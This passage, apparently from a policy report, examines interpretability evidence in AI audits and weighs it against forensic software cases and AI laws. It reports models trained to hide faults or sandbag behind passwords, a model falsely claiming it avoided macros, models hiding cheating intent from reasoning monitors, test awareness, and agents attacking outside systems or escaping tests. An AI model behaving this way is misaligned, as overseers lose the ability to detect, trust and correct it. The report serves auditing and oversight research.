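| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than chatting with the model. None of them requires access to the model's internals, but they do require more access than an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let customers write the start of the model's answer.

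The comparison included five white-box tools, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm overall because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to waste time on false leads.

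Internal evidence sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy. A black-box tool succeeded in 15 of 16. No white-box tool helped with another model, which responded to Anthropic's researchers only with praise. Having that model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour almost every time, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

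These results count against a simple rule that white-box access beats black-box access. The study came from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, who had no obvious reason to make interpretability look bad. But it tested the tools with only one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often failed to use what it found. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed that the model it was investigating was faking its solutions. A better investigator might get more from the same evidence. The study also did not test the translation tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which was published three months later.

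Allowing ten guesses makes every method in the table look more useful than it is, because a regulator who received nine false accusations and one true one would still have to find out which was true.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Their hardest group of models, trained on conversations and then with the tougher method, may better reflect real concealment. On those models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than about 2 percentage points.

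### Models that hide their abilities

A model might also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. If it deliberately fails a test of hacking ability, for example, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could catch this. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

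In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like a real lack of ability.

The probes did better than the black-box methods and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the opposing team had given some models that weren't sandbagging odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these triggered the probes too, so the auditors couldn't tell which positive results to trust. A probe that works well on ordinary text can fail when someone has designed the model to confuse it, and a developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to do that.

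In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors classified two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

The training result is still useful to a developer, who can learn how dangerous a model could be from its performance after the extra training, without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution, but they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities without being trained to. The study included too few models, and only one team of auditors, to supply reliable error rates for any of the methods.

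Behavioural audits can work well when a model isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit. An automated tool generated about 2,100 test conversations across these three models and two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly, which coin flips would do about 3% of the time.

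The automated tool alone flagged only one of the three. It detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall summaries and average scores made those cases hard to distinguish from many milder problems, so someone had to read the worst conversations. No internal evidence was necessary, but the saboteurs sometimes wrote down their intentions, which a more careful saboteur would avoid.

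### Internal evidence before a release

Developers have already used evidence from inside models in release assessments. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda says Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, influenced his thinking. Anthropic then used its translation tool in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

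The most convincing result from the Opus 4.6 audit concerned a fairly minor fault. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. Researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples, so the internal evidence had led them to a correct, specific prediction about something outside the model.

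Another case shows why a second method is useful. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Some descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Features from a sparse autoencoder showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question and had relied on that more than on the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone, which is a much less serious finding than an auditor would have reported from the mentions of deception alone.

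In training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to misleading whoever graded the work, although the model wrote nothing about this. A careful reader could have caught the false declaration from the code alone, so the internal evidence mainly helped to explain it.

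Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that models were aware of being tested but didn't say so. It found such signs in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations.

The comparison with ordinary conversations matters because it checks whether the grader's errors accumulate. For each conversation, the researchers took descriptions of 50 random tokens, and an AI grader marked the whole conversation as aware if it judged any one of them to show awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. If the other 3% had all been independent false alarms, 78% of ordinary conversations (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) would have been marked as aware. The low rate in ordinary use shows that the errors don't accumulate like that.

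Two further checks support the measurements. When researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, the measured rate rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts for eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting the prompts is the better check because it requires no assumption about what any pattern of activity means.

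The tool also missed suspicion that the model stated in writing. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected suspicion. The 50 random tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage, and the tool found no sign of suspicion even in the tokens next to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the tool's percentages only to compare one test with another. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

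In these audits, internal evidence gave researchers leads and helped them interpret behaviour they had already seen. OpenAI, by contrast, decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model did in tests.

### Explanations that failed

Sparse autoencoders were for some time the most promising route to a full account of how a model works, but they have done poorly on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them in 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress directly.

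Other groups have reported similar results. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model. In Anthropic's hidden-objective game, they did not reliably help the agents, even when the agents could search all the training data. A feature was found for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of pleasing a reward model, which was the hidden objective. A method can correctly describe many parts of a model and still miss the part an auditor needs.

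Plausible descriptions can also fail when researchers test them by intervening on the model. In a more direct test in the rabbit experiment, researchers replaced the model's activation with the one reconstructed from the "mouse" description. If the plan for the rhyme was stored there, the model should have written "mouse", but the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model in which earlier research had located the layer that held the plan. In Opus 4.6, the plan may have been in another layer or spread over several tokens, so "the model is planning to say rabbit" was probably true but incomplete.

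In a second experiment, conducted inside Anthropic, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but gave it a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, and when researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. The test was well controlled, since random steering of the same kind had less effect. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced in the version of the model that Anthropic sells to the public, so an outside examiner using that version would not have seen the behaviour that the experiment explained.

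The result can also depend on the choice of layer. The translation tool revealed the planted objective in Haiku 3.5 when researchers trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. The researchers in the game knew from earlier work where to look, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know and could pick the wrong layer, then honestly report that the objective wasn't there.

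There may also be things that no translation can reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could respond to a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour, without being able to describe it. A tool built from a copy of the model might not be able to describe the backdoor either, but a simple probe could still detect it.

### Where the field stands in December 2026

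Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

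The change is happening partly because the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has more real incidents to investigate, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its written account may not show this.

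Interpretability tools are changing quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described a replacement in *Circuits Updates*, because noisy data from some tokens corrupted the original's results. They present the new version as preliminary, but in their tests it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Two auditors using different versions of a tool could therefore get different results from the same activation, just as TrueAllele and STRmix gave different results for the same DNA.

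The computation and reading that the translation tool requires limit how much it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens of description, which a person or another system would then have to read. Probes need little enough computation to run much more widely, but even a probe that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests would raise a million false alarms per billion harmless requests.

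Anthropic already bases monitors for its production models on translation tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

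## What regulators and auditors can now demand

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to show what is happening inside its model before releasing it. The European Union comes closest, because its regulators can demand the weights and examine the model themselves. California and New York rely mostly on what developers write about their own models.

### The European Union's power to inspect

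The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." (An API lets other programs send requests to a model.) The power took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

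The detailed rules extend access well beyond source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model." It may match or exceed the access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention interpretability, but its wording seems broad enough to permit nearly every interpretability method that researchers now use, since reading a model's activations is a way of inspecting its state and steering them is a way of modifying it.

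The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't learn the Commission's tests and train its next model to pass them. In *Pickett*, by contrast, Cybergenetics wanted to watch and film the defence expert.

These powers are investigative, so a developer can still release a model without anyone at the Commission having examined its weights. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market, but it first needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It also needs people to examine the models, and Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

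The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the gap is serious, because the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own tests.

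### What a source-code rule would miss

Article 92 names source code, which would be the right choice for a program like TrueAllele. But a frontier model's code covers only its training. The implementing regulation fills this gap by listing the weights.

Training data isn't on the list, though it was important in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiments and in explaining Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers. The Commission could argue that it may ask for training data because the list is open-ended and some employees can see the data. A developer could answer that Article 92 gives access to the model, not to the data used to make it. The Commission can ask for information about the data under Article 91, but a written answer is a poor substitute for searching the data.

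Other evidence lies outside both the code and the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be:

- poisoned training data;
- a corrupted document in the store that the assistant searches;
- malicious instructions hidden in its input;
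- an update to the model;
- a weak check on who may authorise transactions.

Reading source code would probably reveal only the last of these. An investigator would need the training data or weights for the first, and records of what the assistant read for the next two. Activations and the model's full input text usually last only while the model is running, unless someone saves them.

The model may also have changed before the investigator tests it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider can update a model without telling anyone, and that investigators lack an established way to confirm which version they are testing. An expert could eventually find the change New York's laboratory made to FST by reading the code. Comparing two sets of weights would show that billions of numbers had changed but, by itself, would reveal very little about how the model's behaviour had changed.

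### The EU's Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers that follow this chapter send the AI Office a report on each new model, explaining how they assessed the risks and why they consider them acceptable.

The chapter calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, and most of its examples are behavioural, such as benchmarks and adversarial testing. It also calls for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. Gradients show how a small change in one of the model's numbers would affect its output. Developers must also try to minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging).

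So the Code mentions the data needed for internal evidence but doesn't require anyone to report what that data shows. An evaluator could have access to every activation, run only behavioural tests, and still meet the chapter's requirements if those tests were good enough. The Code does call for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or when the developer has searched and can't find anyone suitable.

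### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also submit summaries to the state covering the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

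The law doesn't require an outside audit, give the state a right to test a model, or mention interpretability. It also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, but no judge does what the court did in *Pickett* and weighs the company's interest in secrecy against someone else's need for the information.

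One part of SB 53 does touch on internal evidence, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model's behaviour looked innocent, interpretability tools might be the only way to discover such an incident. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to look for these incidents, and developers that don't look will have fewer to report.

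New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and a new state office will oversee the developers. The act doesn't require internal evidence either.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who receives it | Internal evidence |
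|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | Give access on request | The Commission and its experts | Permitted, including weights and the model's state |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluate the model and explain the results | AI Office | Access to activations where appropriate, but no findings required |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents | The public and the state | Absent |
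| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and the state | Absent |

### The access auditors have had

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With white-box access, they can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal activity, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documentation, and results of the developer's own tests.

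Developers worry that giving auditors access could lead to theft. To reduce that risk, an auditor could work on the company's premises, or send instructions to a secure system that runs white-box tests and returns the results without releasing the weights. This is a better answer than Anderson's lawyers had, since reading source code normally means seeing the secret itself.

Outside evaluators have since obtained more than chat access to commercial frontier models, but apparently not much white-box access. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. That year, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards with help from both companies, including versions of their models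 with some protections removed. Such access makes behavioural tests much better, but it doesn't provide evidence about the models' internal workings.

Most published white-box audits have come from developers studying their own models or researchers studying openly available ones. Even the UK institute's sandbagging study used models that a team had trained for the exercise. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume that an outside regulator who arrives after an incident will normally have only black-box access. The EU's new powers could change that if the Commission uses them.

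METR's work at Anthropic goes furthest. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an assessment METR published that November took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The EU's 36 evaluators could run about 14 assessments of that size at a time if they did nothing else.

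This access was valuable partly because METR used it to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have had less reason to suspect that.

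But nearly all of the evidence that Bot Mutiny lists is about the company. An evaluator can read every internal memo and still learn nothing from a model's activations. A law that requires "employee-like access" may therefore produce no internal evidence about the model, depending on which employee's access the evaluator gets. An interpretability researcher's access would be much more useful here than a policy analyst's.

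Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. That is a clear improvement on the sealed findings in *Ellis*, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning.

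Independence is another difficulty. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. When the Commission chooses an outside expert, its regulation requires it to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous year. This check is sensible, but it could count against the few people who have recently had deep access and know what to ask for.

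Access also doesn't give auditors a method for judging whether a model is safe. Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks that talk of auditors "verifying" safety is premature, because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could prove false, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. That seems right for the general claim that a model is safe, but auditors can already check narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported and whether its summary matches the results.

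### Proposals and promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make much of this compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". The essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

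- developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model, and the government could block dangerous ones;
- outside evaluators with roughly employee-like access would work inside each company;
- a "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
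- legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Mandatory testing would go well beyond SB 53, and the power to block a model would mean that a bad result had consequences. But none of the principles, as Stanton describes them, requires a developer to show what it has found inside a model. Licensed testers could meet the second principle with behavioural tests alone, even for loss of control, where a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most.

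Critics see regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase about the November plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's earlier essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. When a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called its terms bad. An Anthropic official replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law.

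Anthropic has an interest in such a law because it already employs the staff and hosts the evaluators the law would require, which a smaller rival might struggle to do. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to keep it from choosing the testers and setting the pass marks, but a much weaker reason to have no outside tests.

The plan's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

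For now, the American government relies on companies' promises. In September 2026 technology companies signed a White House accord that Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as voluntary, with internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta didn't sign it.

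Developers' safety frameworks have sometimes been more ambitious about interpretability than any law. When Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it suggested that safety measures for much more capable models might include using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Anthropic called this an unsolved research problem, and it remains unsolved.

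Google DeepMind's 2025 framework proposes starting with automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is working against its overseers. It leaves to future research the other measures that may be necessary once a model can reason effectively in ways that monitors can't follow. Developers may need those measures soon, given how much Claude Mythos 5.2 can do without writing out its reasoning.

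## Arguments for and against requiring internal evidence

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks behavioural tests are enough for the most dangerous models. The disagreement is about whether internal evidence is good enough to make up for what those tests miss, and the forensic cases can settle only part of that question.

### Whether a model can fake its own activations

The best-known case for looking inside models is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He hoped that by 2027 something like an MRI scan for AI could reliably detect most problems. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want, but faking the internal activity behind those answers would be much harder.

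Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that internal evidence is needed because behavioural tests can't reliably detect deception. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls this argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability fails too. Models use the same numbers to represent many concepts, so the concepts overlap, and every tool for separating them leaves some error. Proving that a model isn't deceptive is even harder, because an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't easily tell whether the model is honest or the tools missed something.

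Nanda doubts that either kind of evidence will make superintelligent systems highly safe, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants developers to use both kinds on the dangerous but less capable models that will come first, because two imperfect methods may fail in different cases.

How much an internal audit adds to behavioural tests depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose the tests miss 10% of dangerous models and the audit misses half. If the misses are unrelated, 5% of dangerous models get past both. If the audit catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, 10% still get through. A regulator therefore needs to know how often an internal method catches dangerous models that have passed the behavioural tests, not just its overall detection rate.

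Events since 2025 have mostly favoured Nanda's view. Anthropic's own interpretability team, for example, has adopted narrower aims. But Nanda and Amodei never disagreed much about the law. Amodei also wrote in his essay that it was too early to mandate such scans, since nobody knew what a law should require, and proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability.

The forensic record supports part of Amodei's argument. The Alcotest's buffer overflow was the kind of fault that tests easily miss but a reader of the code can find. However, code can be read without being run, while activations exist only when a model is processing an input. An auditor who never supplies the input that triggers a rare failure will therefore never see the activations that accompany it. White-box access can help auditors search for such inputs, but reading activations on ordinary prompts does not help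 them do so.

Internal evidence is more promising for detecting a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. The relevant activity occurs during the test, when the auditor can observe it and only has to interpret it. The court cases can't show whether this works, because DNA programs don't recognise when they are being tested.

### Undisclosed changes and trade secrets

As with FST, tests done before a change can't show what the change did. This is an argument for requiring developers to announce changes and repeat their tests and sometimes, less strongly, for examining the system's internals. Internal evidence also goes out of date, since a probe fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next.

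The argument from secrecy is broader. Wexler's 2018 law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that companies should have no privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases and should rely on protective orders instead. The privilege is also newer than many judges assume. According to Pamela Samuelson's review for Jotwell, no state had one for criminal cases until California in 1991, and no appeals court used it to keep information from a defendant until *Chubbs* in 2015. Withholding secrets makes more sense in civil cases, where the other side may be a competitor, than in criminal cases, where the defendant is unlikely to be one.

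Secrecy also weakens the incentive to find faults. Caneiro's lawyers had pointed out that the buyers of DNA software don't suffer from its mistakes. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022), in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, add that those buyers most want results that courts will admit. When an Ohio county bought TrueAllele, its records listed the laboratory's ability to skip the admissibility hearing as "a great advantage". If courts admit results without anyone checking the code, better code brings the software company little extra business.

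Outside researchers who might have supplied the missing pressure could not get access to the software. Wexler (2024) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* that researchers at Berkeley had tried to buy a licence to study TrueAllele, but Cybergenetics replied that it "does not provide research licenses." The company's representatives had told courts for years that the program was subject to peer review.

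The usual objection to disclosure, that nobody will pay to develop software that competitors can copy, isn't very convincing for DNA programs. Siems and colleagues point out that a rival with TrueAllele's code would still have to avoid infringing the copyright, run its own validation studies and persuade laboratories to switch to a program that no court had admitted. Programs with secret code still dominate the market even though open-source ones exist.

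The reply is much stronger for a frontier model, because someone who steals the weights can run the model the same day. But a developer can produce internal evidence itself, or let auditors produce it on site, without handing over the weights.

The incentive problem applies only partly to AI. Customers suffer from many of a chatbot's faults and can switch to a competitor, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix them. Customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers, such as an agent attacking another company's computers, so in those cases the market is more like the one for DNA software. But Wexler's remedy is independent scrutiny, and researchers with a licence to run a program could provide much of that without seeing inside it, so the argument supports outside access more than internal evidence.

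### Replacing the black box

Garrett and Rudin would rather replace black boxes than collect evidence about them. They want courts to presume that any AI used in a criminal case must be a "glass box", which people can fully understand, unless the government has strong evidence for an exception.

They argue that this does not reduce accuracy for many of the tasks courts care about. Programs that predict whether someone will be arrested again work from a table of facts such as age and criminal history. Very small models with readable rules predict rearrest about as well as complicated ones. One proposed explanation is that chance plays a large part in who gets arrested, so many different models predict rearrest about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

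Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks are currently best for images, sound and large bodies of text. Such networks can sometimes be made partly interpretable. In 2019 researchers built one that classified birds as accurately as comparable black-box models and showed which features it had used, such as a woodpecker's red cap. But naming birds is a single task with a fixed list of answers. Nobody has built a glass-box model that can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions as well as a frontier model, so a glass-box rule for general models would in effect ban them.

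The rule makes much more sense for narrow decisions. A court that wants a risk score for bail can insist on a simple scoring model, which requires no interpretability research. The forensic record also supports building software that people can check. For example, a criminologist found coding errors in STRmix's written-out calculations.

Garrett and Rudin also make an argument that complicates the case for requiring internal evidence about frontier models. They separate interpretable AI from "explainable" AI, in which people use a second method to try to work out afterwards what a black box did. They object that these explanations are often wrong, that different methods regularly disagree, and that they tend to be worst in close cases, where people need them most. Even a wrong explanation can make the black box look more trustworthy.

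Most internal evidence about frontier models is also after-the-fact explanation, including Anthropic's translations of activations into text. Steering partly answers Garrett and Rudin's objection, and it may not require a complete account of the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Anyone who accepts the objection should want to see the steering results before believing the explanation.

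### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argues the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it works. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug worked. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it produces its results. Requiring an explanation could harm patients if it meant using a less accurate system.

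London's argument depends on being able to verify the result, so it applies only partly to DNA software. Tests can show that a program distinguishes people who contributed DNA to a sample from people who didn't, but not that the size of a likelihood ratio is right.

London also wanted regulators to limit each system to specific tasks for which it had been validated. A general-purpose model released for open-ended use can't meet that condition. Such a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug like aspirin can't do in a clinical trial.

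Medical regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, and sometimes withdraw it, because trials can miss rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of a serious reaction only supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000 for that reaction. Where failures are visible and reversible, AI developers can also monitor their systems after deployment and withdraw them if needed. London seems right about those uses, and internal evidence would add little. His argument is much weaker where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because the reports would come too late to prevent it.

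### False assurance

In *Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux counted two very limited code reviews in STRmix's favour, so a weak inspection became a reason for trust. A regulator could easily make the same mistake with a long interpretability report that had no findings, especially as few people outside the large developers could judge the report's quality.

Interpretability tools cannot show that a model has no faults. This is a serious objection to treating a clean report as proof of safety, but a poor one to collecting the evidence. Anthropic's translation tool helped researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty training data, even though it could not have shown that the model had no other faults.

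A regulator might also find alarming internal evidence and fail to convince anyone. One researcher replied to Nanda's post that people may want to persuade others that a model is deceptive, and doubted that non-behavioural methods could do it. Anderson's lawyers had a similar problem, because they could not point to a single wrong output from TrueAllele. A developer ordered to withdraw a profitable model because of a pattern in its activations would ask what the model had done wrong. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the pattern had led its staff to an example of bad behaviour.

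### Training a model to pass

If a law requires a model's score on a deception probe to stay below some threshold, the developer can train the model until the score is low enough. Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the score, so the model could become less deceptive or could deceive in ways the probe no longer detects.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) reports something like the second outcome in a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and still often cheated.

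A developer can weaken a measure without training on it directly. Suppose the required audit catches a model's hidden fault half the time. After each failed audit, the developer retrains the model and resubmits it, perhaps believing the fault is fixed when it isn't. If the audit results are independent, the chance that the model has passed by the fifth attempt is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%.

Forensic programmers have also suppressed warnings without fixing their cause. FST's programmers made it discard loci with impossible allele frequencies instead of correcting the frequencies, and the Alcotest went into use with its error detector disabled. Neither program was trained to pass a test, but both cases show that a check can easily stop working while the product still appears to work properly.

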